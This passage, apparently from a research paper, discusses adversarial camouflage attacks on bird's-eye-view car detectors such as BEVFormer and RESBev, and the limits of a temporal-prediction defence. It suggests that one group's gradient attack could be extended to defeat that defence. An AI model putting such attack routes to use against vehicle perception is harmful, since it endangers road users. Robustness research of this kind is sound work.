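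Zhuo and colleagues did not test a patch or camouflage that stays on a car, which is a different problem. If the pattern hides the car from the moment it comes into view, no earlier map contains the car, and the prediction will show an empty road. The defence then has to recover the car from current features that the pattern has also corrupted. Cui and colleagues' attack sends gradients through BEVFormer's memory, and it could be extended to send them through RESBev's prediction. Cui and colleagues kept the weights of all their detectors fixed, so they have not tested the attack on a detector trained to resist it.
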